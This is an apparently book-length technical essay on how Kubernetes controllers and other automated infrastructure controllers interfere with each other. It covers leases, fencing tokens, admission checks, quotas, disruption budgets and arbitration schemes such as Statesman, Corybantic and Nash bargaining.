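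### What the check lets through

The version check doesn't stop a controller from overwriting a value it has read. Suppose A is set to keep 3 pods and B is set to keep 10. The server may refuse B's first attempt because A has just written. B then reads version 42, which contains A's value of 3, and changes the value to 10. The server accepts this write because B has read the latest version, which is all the check requires.

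A version check also covers only one object at a time. The two controllers described earlier produced 16 pods instead of a combined total of 10. Each changed only its own Deployment, so every version check would have passed. Database engineers call a concurrent run serializable if its result matches what the actors could have produced by running one after another in some order. The controllers' run was not serializable, because taking turns would have produced 10 pods.

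### Acting on an old copy

Controllers usually read objects from a local copy, called a cache, instead of requesting each one from the API server. The server sends them a stream of changes to keep the cache current. Kubernetes' *KEP-5647* (2025), a design proposal on outdated caches, explains that a change may take anywhere from milliseconds to minutes to arrive, and that a controller normally can't measure the delay.

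When a controller tries to update an object from an old copy, the version check rejects the update. But a new pod has no earlier version to check against. Suppose a controller that should keep three pods running finds only two. It creates one, then runs again before the new pod appears in its cache. It still counts two, so it creates another, and the cluster ends up with four.

Some controllers already had their own ways of waiting for a new pod to appear. Version 1.36, released in April 2026, added a more general safeguard to four controllers that create and delete pods, including the ReplicaSet and StatefulSet controllers. Each one records the resource version of its last write and, on its next pass over the same object, compares it with the latest version in its cache (Kubernetes, 2026). If the cache is behind, the controller skips the object, continues with others, and tries again later.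 This requires a way to determine which of two versions is newer, not just whether they are equal. In *KEP-5504*, michaelasp proposed the change that made versions comparable in this way, and it became stable in version 1.35.

In August 2026, version 1.37 extended the safeguard to the horizontal autoscaler. According to the release announcement from Kubernetes (2026), it also added a stricter variant for controllers such as the one that monitors nodes. Each node regularly renews its own lease to show that it is alive, and a controller with an old cache can wrongly treat a healthy node's lease as expired. Under the stricter variant, the controller queries the API server directly before taking a disruptive step.

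The basic safeguard covers only a controller's own writes. If another controller changed something a second ago, the cache may not include that change yet, and the first controller will go ahead anyway. KEP-5647 explicitly rules out giving every controller a consistent view of the cluster. The controller keeps the remembered versions in memory, so a restart erases them, and the proposal leaves restarts for further work. The proposal's main risk is that a bug in the version comparison keeps a controller from ever resuming. Even a controller without such a bug can look stuck while it waits, so Kubernetes now counts the skipped passes.

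### How a lease works

Operators often run three copies of the cluster's control programs on separate machines so that the cluster keeps working if one machine fails. If all three copies were active, they would repeat each other's work, so they elect one as leader through a Lease object. The Lease records the holder's name, the time of the last renewal, how long the claim lasts, and how many times the holder has changed.

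pkg.go.dev's *leaderelection* (2024), the documentation of the library that most Kubernetes controllers use for this, lists three default times. The leader renews its claim about every 2 seconds. If it fails to renew for 10 seconds, it gives up the role. Another copy may take over only when it has seen no change to the lease for 15 seconds.

Two copies may try to take an expired lease at the same moment. According to a reply in the online discussion *Trying to understand Lease Lock*, both read the lease at the same resource version and try to write their own name into it, but only one update succeeds. The lease therefore depends on the version check to stop both copies from taking it.

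The five seconds between 10 and 15 are a safety margin, since a leader that loses contact with the API server should have stopped before another copy starts. Each copy measures the 15 seconds on its own clock, starting when it last saw the lease change. It doesn't rely on the times written in the lease, because another machine's clock may be wrong. The clocks can show different times, but they have to run at similar speeds. By the library's rule of thumb, the default settings tolerate one clock running 15 ÷ 10 = 1.5 times as fast as another.

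A longer lease tolerates a slower API server, but it leaves the role empty for longer after a crash. A planned shutdown doesn't need that wait. In version 1.37, the program that runs the built-in controllers removes its name from the lease when it exits, so a successor can start at once. Kubernetes' *KEP-5366* (2025) requires every controller in the program to stop before the program releases the lease, and warns that otherwise the cluster will briefly have two leaders.

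### A pause longer than the lease

A leader that freezes and then resumes is harder to deal with than one that crashes, because a crashed leader makes no more changes. Suppose a controller sends the addresses of a service's pods to a load balancer outside the cluster. Copy A of the controller is the leader, and copy B is on standby.

| Seconds | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | A renews its lease and prepares a list of addresses |
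| 1 | A's machine freezes before the list goes out |
| 16 | B has seen no renewal for 15 seconds and takes the lease |
| 17 | B sends a newer list, because some of the pods have moved |
| 31 | A's machine resumes, and A's request replaces the new list with the old one |
| 32 | A finds that it has lost the lease and shuts down |

Nothing makes the load balancer refuse A's delayed request, so it sends users to pods that no longer exist until B compares the lists again and repairs the damage. If the request had deleted a disk, B could not have undone the deletion.

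Kubernetes' *leaderelection.go* (2015), the library's source file, opens with a warning that the implementation "does not guarantee that only one client is acting as a leader". The warning is still in the library's 2025 releases.

A program's write can arrive after its lease has run out. *How to do distributed locking* (Kleppmann, 2016), the best-known account of the problem, notes that the database HBase once had this bug. Programs in some languages stop now and then to clear unused memory, and those pauses have occasionally lasted for minutes. Network delays can make a write late even if the program never pauses. In one incident at GitHub, the network delayed packets by about 90 seconds.

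Checking its lease just before writing doesn't help A, because the pause can fall between the check and the write. The Enactor in the AWS outage had the same gap between its freshness check and its change.

### Fencing tokens

Kleppmann's solution is to have the storage check each write when it arrives. Each time the lock service grants the lease, it issues a number, called a fencing token, that is higher than the last. In Kleppmann's example, client 1 gets token 33 and then freezes. Its lease expires, and client 2 gets the lease with token 34 and writes to the storage, which records the token. When client 1 resumes and sends its write with token 33, the storage rejects it because it has already accepted a higher number.

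The storage can still accept client 1's late write if client 2 has read the data but not yet written anything, because the storage has not yet received token 34. Client 2 would then overwrite that change using outdated data. Client 2 can prevent this by sending its token when it reads, so that the storage rejects token 33 from then on.

etcd, the data store underneath Kubernetes, comes with a small program that acts out Kleppmann's scenario. Its description, *contrib/lock/README.md*, concedes that a lock service based on leases generally cannot keep two processes apart. In the sample run that etcd prints, the user pauses client 1, revokes its lease and lets client 2 write. When client 1 resumes, the storage refuses its write because it carries an old lease version.

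In the load balancer example, A's request would have needed a token, and the load balancer would have needed code to compare tokens. Kubernetes has neither. The Lease object contains a number that goes up each time the lease changes hands. This number seems usable as a token, but controllers don't attach it to their other writes and the API server doesn't check it.

For changes inside the cluster, resource versions block some delayed writes. If A's delayed write updates an object that B has since changed, the API server rejects it as out of date. The server accepts the write if B hasn't changed that object, or if A is creating a new object or sending a patch without a version.

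Kleppmann's article criticized Redlock, a locking method for the database Redis. Redlock's designer, antirez (2016), replied the next day, arguing that people need locks most where the shared resource has no checks of its own, for instance when a program calls another company's service or moves a physical object. He also asked why anyone would need a strong lock if the storage can reject late writes.

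The first point is a real limit on fencing, and it applies to any controller that manages equipment outside the cluster. But the lease is no safer there, because a late write can still get through and nobody has a good way to stop it. The second point is largely right, and Kleppmann's own distinction between two uses of a lock helps to explain why. Some locks protect data, while others only save effort, so that if one fails, two machines do the same work and the bill goes up by a few cents. With fencing, the storage protects the data and the lease only has to save effort, so it doesn't need to be perfect. antirez also proposed an alternative in which a client marks the resource with a random token and later writes only if the mark is still there. That also depends on the storage making a check at the moment of writing.

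Most of Kubernetes' controllers probably don't need fencing because they keep checking their work. If two leaders overlap for a second, they might create an extra pod, which the next check removes.

### A lease on a cloud resource

Config Connector, Google's tool for managing cloud resources, uses leases for a different purpose. Two teams can describe the same cloud resource in two namespaces (separate named areas of a cluster). If one team wanted a storage bucket to keep files for 30 days and the other wanted 90, Config Connector would keep switching the bucket between the two settings.

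Google Cloud's *Managing conflicts with multiple Config Connector resources* describes how a lease prevents this. Config Connector attaches two labels to the bucket itself, one with the ID of the namespace that holds the lease and one with an expiry time 40 minutes ahead. It extends the lease when less than 20 minutes remain. Another namespace can take the bucket only if the holder label is empty or the expiry time has passed. Until then, the second team's object shows the status "ManagementConflict" and the bucket stays at 30 days.

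Because the claim is on the bucket, every copy of Config Connector that tries to manage the bucket will find the claim. The second team also gets an error it can act on, which neither side got in the fights described earlier. But the lease goes to whoever came first, and the holder can keep it indefinitely. If the first team's Config Connector stops working for long enough, the lease expires, the second team's copy takes over, and the bucket changes to 90 days without anyone deciding that it should.

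This protection is off by default, and users have to turn it on with an annotation. It doesn't work for cloud resources that can't carry labels. It also can't distinguish between two objects in the same namespace that point to the same resource, since both would have the same holder ID. An engineer who edits the bucket with another tool can ignore the labels.

### Choosing the leader

An ordinary Kubernetes lease also goes to whichever copy of a controller claims it first. During an upgrade, that can be a new-version copy, even though controllers should stay on the old version until every API server has the new one. Kubernetes' *KEP-4355* estimates about a 25% chance that a new controller will run alongside old API servers when operators upgrade three machines one at a time. During a rollback, this overlap is almost certain.

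Under the proposed remedy, coordinated leader election, the copies only register as candidates, and a coordinator picks the one with the oldest version and writes its name into the lease. If a better candidate turns up later, the coordinator marks the lease, and the current leader stops renewing it. The handover relies on the leader's cooperation, and no other copy can take over until the lease expires. Kubernetes' *Coordinated Leader Election* lists the feature as beta since version 1.33, and it is off by default.

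The designers also considered running an active coordinator on every API server, and worked out how two of them might repeatedly undo each other's choices. Coordinator A elects X. Coordinator B, whose cache is out of date, still ranks Y first, so it ends X's term and elects Y. A then ends Y's term, and so on. This is interference, because both coordinators apply the same rule and would choose the same candidate if they had the same data. To prevent this, the proposal describes recording in the lease the versions of the data behind each decision, so that a coordinator with older data would have to leave the lease alone.

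That fix fails when the coordinators follow different rules. If an upgrade changes how the coordinator ranks candidates, an old coordinator and a new one can choose different leaders even when both have perfect data. The proposal warns that this could cause conflicts during an upgrade. Kubernetes uses a single active coordinator, selected through an ordinary lease, so only one rule applies at a time, though it may not be the one the engineers would have picked.

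### Taking turns with incompatible goals

The same limit applies to the GitOps tool that sets 3 pods and the autoscaler that sets 10. Leader election doesn't stop them from conflicting, because each has its own lease, which only prevents copies of the same controller from acting at once. If an engineer made them share one lease on the number of pods and take 15-minute turns, the number would switch between 3 and 10 with each turn.

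No write would arrive late or be based on an old reading, and every fencing token would be current. The run would also be serializable, since the two controllers would act one after another. But for half of every hour the service would have 3 pods for a load that needs 10. Under the assumptions of the earlier example, it would be short of pods for about 31 minutes an hour, compared with 10 minutes when the controllers overrode each other freely. Taking turns would cut the churn from 140 replaced pods an hour to 14, so a detector that counts updates would be less likely to flag a problem.

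## What can checks at the point of writing prevent?

Leases and version checks don't check the value that a controller writes, so taking turns still leaves the service short of pods. An engineer who knows that a service needs at least 8 pods can have the API server refuse any write that sets a lower number. The server does this through admission control, a set of checks that can change or refuse a write before it is stored. The checks apply to any controller's requests to create, change or delete objects. They don't apply to reads, according to the Kubernetes documentation, so they can't keep a controller from working with old data.

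### The path of one write

Suppose the ReplicaSet controller asks the API server to create a pod for the shop's checkout service. The request passes through five stages:

1. The server establishes which account sent the request and whether that account may create pods in this namespace.
2. Mutating steps run. They can rewrite the request, for example to add a setting, and they can also refuse it.
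3. The server checks that the result is a well-formed pod.
4. Validating steps run. They can only accept or refuse.
5. The server stores the pod, and the scheduler can look for a node.

Kubernetes' *Dynamic Admission Control* describes validating steps that run after all the rewriting, so they check the version that the server will store. The permission check in stage 1 doesn't examine values, so an account that may edit a Deployment can pass it whether it sets the number of pods to 3 or 3,000. Only the later stages can treat the two differently.

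Some steps are built into the API server. Engineers can add their own as webhooks, separate programs that the server calls over the network while the request waits. They can also write policies, short expressions that the server evaluates itself. One policy published by DevOpsCube, a newsletter for infrastructure engineers, uses the expression `object.spec.replicas <= 5` to refuse any Deployment with more than 5 pods. Policies that rewrite requests came later than policies that only refuse them. Kubernetes' *KEP-3962* (2023) lists them as stable since version 1.36, and they are now on by default.

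### Mutating steps that disagree

A write has to pass every validating step, so the order of those steps doesn't affect the outcome. Order does matter for the mutating steps, because each one works on the output of the one before. *The Wonders and Woes of Webhooks*, a talk for practitioners, warns that Kubernetes does not guarantee this order.

Suppose one step gives a memory limit to every container that lacks one, and another adds a logging container to every pod. If the limit step runs first, the logging container has no limit, and a validating rule that requires limits rejects the pod. In the opposite order, the pod passes. Cai's *Admission Webhooks Configuration and Debugging Best Practices* describes a setting that makes the server call a webhook again if a later step has changed the object. With this setting, the limit step runs again and gives the logging container a limit.

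A step that may run twice has to be idempotent, meaning that running it again doesn't change its earlier result. A logging step that always adds a container would add two. A step that raises the memory request by 10% would turn 1,000 megabytes into 1,100 and then 1,210. On a Deployment, the memory step would add another 10% whenever a controller read the object and wrote it back, even if the server never called the step twice for one request.

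Running the steps again resolves interference, since a pod with two containers and two limits satisfies both steps in the example. It can't help if one step sets the number of pods to 3 and another sets it to 10. Cai describes the repeat call as "best effort", and the server does not keep calling the steps until they agree, so the request can't loop forever. The server stores whichever value was set last and returns no error to the step whose value was overwritten, which makes this a silent override within a single write.

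### When a checker is unavailable

If a webhook crashes or loses its network connection, its failure policy determines what happens to the requests it should have checked. The default, "fail", refuses them all, and "ignore" lets them all through.

Refusing everything while a webhook is down can stop a cluster from repairing itself. If the webhook runs as pods in the cluster and has to approve every new pod, once all its copies are down, the server refuses their replacements. The example configuration in *The Wonders and Woes of Webhooks* exempts the namespace that holds the cluster's own components so that they can still start. Letting everything through keeps the cluster running, but an object that breaks the rule remains after the webhook recovers, because admission control checks an object only when it is written. That may be acceptable for a missing accounting label, but less so for a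 limit that protects a database.

Policies inside the API server avoid the network call, but they need the same setting for expressions that fail to evaluate. Since version 1.37, the server can also load policies and webhook settings from files on its own disk (a beta feature). These apply as soon as the server starts, and they can stop a privileged user or program from deleting the policies stored in the cluster.

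### A quota that refuses a pod

A quota caps what one namespace may use, such as its number of pods or total processor time. The API server keeps a running total in the quota object and refuses any pod that would exceed the cap.

Suppose a namespace has a quota of 18 pods. It contains a payments service with 3 pods and the service whose two autoscalers kept adding pods, now at 13. The horizontal autoscaler raises the second service's desired number of pods to 17. The quota doesn't block this write, which only changes a number. The ReplicaSet controller then tries to create four pods. The server accepts two, which brings the namespace to 18, and refuses the other two.

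The service now runs 15 pods. With use at 87% and a target of 70%, the autoscaler's rule gives 19, so the number of pods requested in the Deployment rises once more, to 19, and stays there. The quota has limited the waste to 5 extra pods, compared with 40 in the earlier example, although the autoscalers' targets are as incompatible as before.

The payments service may also be harmed. If one of its pods fails, the replacement needs a place under the same quota, and the other service has four pods waiting for a place. The server gives the place to whichever request arrives first.

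A version check covers only one object, so a quota that counts many objects keeps their total in a single one. If two requests to create pods arrive when there is only one place left in the quota, both try to raise the total, and the version check rejects one of them. When the server retries the rejected request, it finds the quota full.

### A budget that refuses an eviction

A disruption budget sets how many pods of an application must stay available. The API server checks this budget when it handles an eviction, which is a request to shut down a running pod in an orderly way. According to *KEP-4563* (2024), a Kubernetes design proposal on evictions, the programs that make these requests include the descheduler, the cluster autoscaler and the command that drains a node (empties it for maintenance).

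Suppose the checkout service has 10 pods and a budget that requires 8. An engineer is draining a node, the descheduler is correcting an uneven placement, and the cluster autoscaler is removing a mostly idle node. Each would evict two of the pods, so together they could remove six at once and leave four.

| Event | Result | Evictions still allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Ten pods are available | | 2 |
| The drain command asks to evict a pod | Accepted | 1 |
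| The descheduler asks to evict another | Accepted | 0 |
| The cluster autoscaler asks to evict a third | Refused | 0 |
| A replacement pod becomes ready | | 1 |
| The cluster autoscaler asks again | Accepted | 0 |

All six evictions can eventually happen, as replacements become ready. The three programs don't need to communicate or have any information about each other. The budget object holds the number of evictions still allowed, and the server lowers that number before removing a pod, so two simultaneous requests can't both use the last allowed eviction.

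However, the budget restricts only evictions. In the conflict between the GitOps tool and the autoscaler, each reset to 3 makes the ReplicaSet controller delete seven pods directly, and a budget of 8 doesn't prevent this. The scheduler can also remove low-priority pods to make room for more important ones. It chooses pods that no budget protects when it can, but according to KEP-4563 it will violate budgets if it can't free enough room otherwise.

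A fixed minimum also works badly with an autoscaler. If the checkout service shrinks to 4 pods at night, a minimum of 8 blocks every eviction until morning, and node maintenance has to wait. Some teams run a program that adjusts the budget to the current number of pods, but it lags slightly. If the service grows from 4 pods to 10 while the budget still requires only 3, the server would briefly allow 7 evictions. A team running a single copy of a service has to choose between no protection and a budget that blocks maintenance altogether. The proposal reports that some administrators ignore budgets, at the risk of outages and lost data.

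### Asking before evicting

*The Future of Kubernetes Node Lifecycle*, a 2026 talk, points out that a budget can block a disruption but can't warn the application to prepare for one, for instance by saving its work. KEP-4563 proposes a new object, the EvictionRequest, for this.

Each program trying to remove a pod creates its own EvictionRequest. A new controller combines the requests for that pod into one eviction process. The pod lists its responders, programs that can help remove it safely, and the controller activates them one at a time in order of priority. A responder might copy data to another node, or start a replacement before the old pod stops. If a responder reports no progress for 20 minutes, the controller moves on to the next. When no responders are left, the controller falls back on an ordinary eviction, which the disruption budget can still block. The process stops if every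 program withdraws its request.

Kubernetes has postponed the feature more than once. In August 2026 the proposal still scheduled the first, experimental version for Kubernetes 1.37. It now lists 1.38, which Kubernetes plans to release on 16 December. Linuxiac's *Kubernetes 1.38 Set to Improve Resource Management and Pod Evictions* (2026) lists safer evictions among the expected changes. The proposal defers support in the Deployment controller and the autoscalers, so the first version will do little until other projects adopt it. Uber, NVIDIA and Datadog have expressed interest.

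The design should prevent much of the interference between evicting programs, and between those programs and the application. It does less to address conflicting goals. A responder can decline to help, but it can't veto the eviction. A responder can also keep reporting progress without making any, and the only safeguard proposed is for administrators to watch how long evictions take.

### One acceptable write at a time

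A budget can't detect an endless loop like the descheduler's repeated eviction of ten pods. With a minimum of 9 available pods, the server would allow one eviction, refuse more until the replacement was ready, and then allow the next. The loop would be slower and safer for users, but it would never end. A minimum of 10 would stop the loop, but it would also block every node drain that affected the service.

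Similarly, a rule that keeps the number of pods between 3 and 10 accepts every write from the two controllers fighting over 3 and 10. A validating step can compare the new value with the one it replaces, but it would need a record of past writes, like the fight detectors described earlier, to recognise that the same two values keep returning.

A series of correct decisions can also leave every job stuck. Suppose a quota allows 10 pods, and two training jobs each need 6 pods before they can start. If their requests alternate, each job gets 5 pods and both wait indefinitely, although they could have run one after the other. Gang scheduling, a beta feature in Kubernetes 1.37, addresses the same problem for space on nodes by placing a group of pods only if all of them fit. It acts after the pods are created, so it would not help two jobs stuck on a quota.

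### Refusal and retry

A refusal at least gives the controller an error, but a level-based controller will normally try again. The command that drains a node retries a blocked eviction every five seconds. With 20 blocked pods, that makes 14,400 ineffective requests an hour.

Waiting longer after each refusal reduces the load but slows recovery. The ReplicaSet controller's wait can grow to 1,000 seconds, so the missing pods may take about 17 minutes to appear after an engineer raises a quota. KEP-4563 also uses growing waits, and counts an eviction as failed after three unsuccessful attempts so that engineers can find it. The proposal still warns that many blocked evictions could slow the API server, which is one reason it lets administrators cancel them.

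Retrying doesn't lead a controller to a compromise either. DevOpsCube's limit of 5 pods applies to ordinary writes to a Deployment, but the horizontal autoscaler changes the number of pods through a separate "scale" request, which the rule as printed does not match. The autoscaler could therefore set it to 10. The server would then refuse the next ordinary update, perhaps a security fix, because the updated object would still specify 10 pods.

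Suppose the engineer extends the rule to cover scale requests. A service with 3 pods needs 10, so the autoscaler requests 7, the most it can request in one step. The server rejects the request, and the autoscaler sends it again 15 seconds later. It never requests 5, which the rule would allow, so the service stays at 3. Setting the autoscaler's maximum to 5 would have given the service two more pods.

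### Rewriting instead of refusing

A mutating step could reduce the number to 5 instead of refusing the request. The service would get its two extra pods, but the step would repeatedly override the autoscaler. Every 15 seconds, the autoscaler would find 5 pods, request more, and receive a successful response, even though the server had stored 5 again.

The loop between Strimzi and Kyverno, described earlier, is a documented case of a controller and a policy tool conflicting in this way. Kyverno can apply its rules during admission, so the write that removed its note could also trigger Kyverno to put the note back. Strimzi could end the loop by not changing the note, but the autoscaler can't avoid changing the number of pods, because its job is to set that number.

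The autoscaler's conflict would also be harder to detect than the conflicts between controllers. Its events would record repeated successful increases, but the stored number would stay at 5, so a detector that counts changes to the object would find none.

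## Can incompatible goals be weighed instead of kept apart?

An admission rule applies the same limit to every request, regardless of its importance. An arbiter can instead compare proposals from several controllers and decide which to carry out. It can also compromise, for example by running 6 pods when one controller requests 4 and another requests 8. Engineers have designed arbiters for data-centre networks and server power, and the designs differ mainly in how much information the arbiter has about each controller's goal.

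### Merging proposals under safety rules

Statesman is a Microsoft service that stands between a data centre's network and the programs that manage it. *A Network-State Management Service* (Sun, Mahajan and colleagues, 2014) introduces it with an example of two programs interfering with each other. Two switches connect a group of racks to the rest of the network. One program tries to shut down the first switch because it is corrupting data, and another tries to take the second offline to upgrade its software. Either change is safe alone, but making both at once cuts the racks off from the network.

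Under Statesman, the programs can't change the network directly. A change goes through four steps:

1. A program reads the observed state, which describes the network as it is now.
2. The program writes a proposed state, containing only the changes it wants.
3. A checker drops any change that has become impossible, resolves clashes with changes it has already accepted, and tests the result against the safety rules.
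4. If the result passes, the changes join the target state, and a separate component updates the network to match.

The checker also models how settings depend on each other. A switch can't carry traffic during an upgrade, for example, so a proposal to upgrade it conflicts with a proposal to route traffic through it, even though the two would change different settings. Kubernetes' ownership records don't include these dependencies, which is why they didn't reveal the loop between the two autoscalers.

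Microsoft ran Statesman with two safety rules. Every rack had to stay connected, and 99% of the pairs of racks in a data centre had to keep at least half their normal capacity. In one recorded case, a program was upgrading 40 switches, four in each of ten groups of racks. It kept proposing upgrades until Statesman refused one, so it upgraded two switches per group at a time. Then a second program shut down a faulty link in the fourth group, which cut one rack to 75% of its capacity. Statesman now allowed fewer simultaneous upgrades in that group, so the first program slowed down until it reached the fifth group, though neither program had any information about the other.

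When Statesman refuses a request, it returns a machine-readable reason, such as a broken safety rule. The upgrade program was written to handle refusals and used them to find the limit. The autoscaler that kept requesting 7 pods under a limit of 5 also got an error, but it had no code for turning the error into a smaller request.

When two programs propose different values for the same setting, Statesman accepts the newer proposal by default. Engineers can instead turn on locks with two priority levels, as Microsoft did for the links between data centres. There, the upgrade program takes a high-priority lock on a router. The program that directs traffic can then no longer get its own low-priority lock, so it moves traffic elsewhere. The upgrade starts once the router carries no traffic.

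At the time of the paper, Statesman ran in ten data centres and managed 1.5 million variables. A round of checking took 0.5 to 7.6 seconds in most of them, and 99% of rounds in the most complex one finished within 11.2 seconds. Sun and colleagues advise that programs using Statesman work on a scale of minutes, which would be slow for an autoscaler that checks every 15 seconds.

Neither method weighs one goal against another. If two controllers kept proposing 3 and 10 pods, and both values passed the safety rules, the newer proposal would win each time and the number would keep alternating. The Statesman paper reports that such direct conflicts were rare in Microsoft's traces. That is good evidence for Microsoft's network, but only two programs were in full production, and they had quite different jobs.

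### Managers that set each other's targets

In *No "Power" Struggles* (2008), Raghavendra, Ranganathan and colleagues arrange controllers in layers, so that one controller's output becomes another's target. They study five controllers that manage electricity use in a data centre. An efficiency controller slows a server's processor when there is little work. A server manager keeps the server under a power limit, and two more managers do the same for an enclosure of servers and for a whole group. The fifth controller moves work onto fewer servers and turns the empty ones off.

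Without coordination, these programs conflict much as those in the earlier cases did. The efficiency controller and the server manager both set the processor's speed, so one can speed up a processor that the other has just slowed to prevent overheating. A shared measurement can also create a feedback loop. A slowed server does less work, and the fifth program can wrongly treat this as spare capacity and move even more work there.

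The remedy for the first conflict is to let only the efficiency controller set the processor's speed. It adjusts the speed to keep the processor busy for a target share of the time, say 75%. When the server uses too much power, the server manager raises that target, for example to 90%. The processor is then less busy than the target, so the efficiency controller lowers the speed, which reduces the power. It would respond the same way to a drop in work, and it needs no information about the power limit. The higher layers work similarly. The enclosure manager assigns each server a power limit, and the server follows the lower of that limit and its own.

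The layers also run at different speeds. In the tests, the efficiency controller acted at every time step, the server manager every 5 steps, and the program that moves work every 500. As in the earlier examples, this lets the faster loops settle before the slower ones act. Raghavendra and colleagues sketch a proof that the two innermost loops are stable, assuming the workload changes slowly.

They tested the design in a simulation driven by records from 180 servers at nine companies. The figures below compare each arrangement with no power management.

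| | Power saved | Performance lost | Server power limit exceeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small blade server, coordinated | 64% | 3% | 5% |
| Small blade server, uncoordinated | 72% | 12% | 8% |
| Larger server, coordinated | 57% | 6% | 7% |
| Larger server, uncoordinated | 63% | 19% | 1% |

Coordination clearly protected performance, but it saved less power and, on the larger server, led to more breaches of the power limit. Tighter limits strengthened the case for coordination on the blade servers, where breaches fell to 2% with it and rose to 28% without it. In the paper's small trial on a real machine, the two innermost programs ran without coordination under sustained heavy load and let the server overheat until its thermal protection took over.

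On the blade servers, coordination gives up 8 percentage points of power savings to keep 9 points of performance. Ignoring the breaches, a company that valued a point of power savings at more than 1.125 points of performance would prefer the uncoordinated version. The simulation can't be used to determine how much a company should value one against the other.

Nesting works well here because the goals have a natural order. An overheated server is useless, so preventing overheating comes first. The same arrangement would suit the GitOps tool and the autoscaler if the 3 in Git were a strict budget limit, because the tool could then set it as the autoscaler's maximum. But the outer controller always takes priority, even when the service badly needs more pods.

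### Putting a price on every proposal

*Corybantic* (AuYoung, Banerjee and colleagues, 2013) presents a design of the same name for software-defined networks, in which programs decide centrally how equipment handles traffic. The design has no fixed order of controllers. Wang describes its repeating cycle in *Corybantic and Athens*, a university lecture that reproduces part of the paper. Some controllers propose small changes, and every controller puts a value on every proposal, ideally in dollars. A coordinator adds up the values and picks the proposal with the highest total, if any total is positive, and the affected controllers carry it out.

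Suppose a power controller proposes turning off a network switch, which would save $4 an hour in electricity. During the day, the controller responsible for service guarantees estimates that this would lose $6 an hour in revenue. The net loss would be $2 an hour, so the switch stays on. At night, the lost revenue falls to $1 an hour, so the switch goes off for a net gain of $3. If one controller always had priority, the decision would have been the same at both times.

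Controllers are supposed to account for the overhead of each change, such as moving a running program to another machine. This discourages them from going back and forth, because each reversal must bring more benefit than overhead. Wang's lecture still lists oscillation as an open question, along with how large proposals should be and how many each controller should make.

The Statesman paper objects that this kind of coordination requires every program to interpret the changes that all the others plan, and that engineers would have to retest the whole set whenever they added or changed one. The objection is partly right. A Corybantic controller doesn't need the reasons for another controller's proposal, because proposing changes and valuing them are separate steps. But it does have to predict how any proposal would affect its own goal, including proposals from controllers that didn't exist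 when its developers wrote it. *Toward Systematic Detection and Resolution of Network Control Conflicts* (Volpano, Sun and Xie, 2014), by contrast, criticises Corybantic as too coarse because it does not model the combined objectives of several controllers. The paper proposes describing each controller as a formal machine with a limited number of states.

### Voting without prices

Dollar values are hard to produce. A controller that protects against equipment failure can calculate how many machines would survive the loss of a rack, but converting that number into dollars requires a guess about customers. *Democratic Resolution of Resource Conflicts Between SDN Control Programs* (AuYoung, Ma and colleagues, 2014) replaces dollar values with votes. Wang calls the system Athens and describes it as a revision of Corybantic.

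An example in the lecture has four racks, each with room for eight virtual machines, and a customer who needs five. A fault-tolerance controller spreads them over all four racks, so that losing any one rack costs the customer at most two machines. A bandwidth controller puts all five in one rack, where they can communicate without using the links between racks, but the customer loses all five if that rack fails. Spreading them out requires bandwidth between racks. Each machine needs 100 megabits per second, so the link to the rack with two of the machines has to reserve 200.

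Each controller must provide two of three functions: proposing an arrangement, choosing between two arrangements, and rating an arrangement numerically. A third controller in the example manages space in the switches' tables. It rules out arrangements that would overload a switch and otherwise favours those that use less space, but it doesn't propose any itself.

The right voting method for a network depends on two properties, precision and parity. Precision is how accurately a controller can compare proposals. A precise controller can report that one arrangement offers twice as much protection as another, while a less precise one can only rank them. Parity is how easily the controllers' ratings can be put on a common scale. Corybantic assumes parity by using dollars. *Network Resource Allocation Proposals* (AuYoung, Ma and colleagues, 2017), a related patent application, describes votes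 cast as rankings or pairwise comparisons, and a coordinator that can try to infer the measure behind a controller's votes.

AuYoung and colleagues found that voting produced better allocations than fixed priorities or letting the controllers take turns. Voting also lets developers keep their controllers' goals and methods private, which matters when the developers work for competing companies.

But rankings don't show how much a controller loses when it doesn't get its first choice. Suppose one controller ranks 4 pods first, then 6, then 8, and another has the opposite order. Pairwise votes and a points count both end in ties, whether 6 pods is nearly ideal for both controllers or nearly useless. A third controller would break the tie, but then the result depends on which controllers are installed. If a team adds a power controller that also prefers fewer pods, 4 wins by two votes to one,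 although nothing about the service has changed.

### Four, six or eight pods

Numerical scores can break the tie without a third controller. Suppose a cost controller and a latency controller, which wants fast responses, have to agree on the number of pods for the checkout service. If they don't agree, they fight over the number, and each gives that outcome a score of 0. They score the alternatives as follows:

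| Pods | Cost controller | Latency controller | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9 | 1 | 10 | 9 |
| 6 | 6 | 5 | 11 | 30 |
| 8 | 2 | 10 | 12 | 20 |

With fixed priority, the answer is 4 if cost comes first and 8 if latency does. The lower-priority controller's scores don't affect it.

A weighted sum multiplies each controller's score by a weight and picks the number of pods *n* with the highest total:

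*w*₁*u*₁(*n*) + *w*₂*u*₂(*n*)

Here *u*₁ and *u*₂ are the scores and *w*₁ and *w*₂ the weights. With equal weights the arbiter picks 8.

The Nash bargaining product, which the mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950, measures each side's gain over what it would get without an agreement, and multiplies the gains:

(*u*₁(*n*) − *d*₁) × (*u*₂(*n*) − *d*₂)

*d*₁ and *d*₂ are the scores the two sides get if they fail to agree, both 0 here. The product is largest at 6 pods. Maximising the product favours outcomes that give both sides a reasonable gain, since a very small gain for either one lowers the product.

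So the same scores lead to 4, 6 or 8 pods, depending on the rule. The weighted sum is also very sensitive to its weights. If latency has a weight of 1, the sum gives 6 pods only when the cost weight is between 1.25 and about 1.33. A lower cost weight gives 8 pods, and a higher one gives 4.

### When one side exaggerates

Suppose the team that runs the cost controller doubles all its scores, to 18, 12 and 4. The sums become 19, 17 and 14, and the arbiter now picks 4 pods instead of 8. A 35% increase would have been enough. The team could also inflate its scores without being dishonest, since reporting them in cents while the other controller uses dollars multiplies them by 100.

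The Nash product doesn't have this problem. Doubling one side's scores doubles all three products, so 6 pods still wins. The two sides' scores don't need to be on the same scale, which removes one of the hardest problems with Corybantic's use of dollars.

Multiplying the scores still leaves room for subtler exaggeration. If the latency controller lowers its score for 6 pods from 5 to 2, the products become 9, 12 and 20, and the arbiter picks 8. The cost controller can do the same by scoring the options 9, 1 and 0. If the latency scores are honest, the products are then 9, 5 and 0, and the arbiter picks 4.

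The result also depends on the score for failing to agree. Suppose the latency controller writes more often than the other controller, so its setting would hold most of the time in a fight, and it scores that outcome at 4 instead of 0. It would now be worse off with 4 pods than in a fight, so the arbiter excludes that option. Its gain over fighting is 1 with 6 pods and 6 with 8 pods. The products are then 6 and 12, and the arbiter picks 8 pods. A controller that does well in a fight therefore gets more from the agreement, which gives its developers a reason to make it overwrite others faster.

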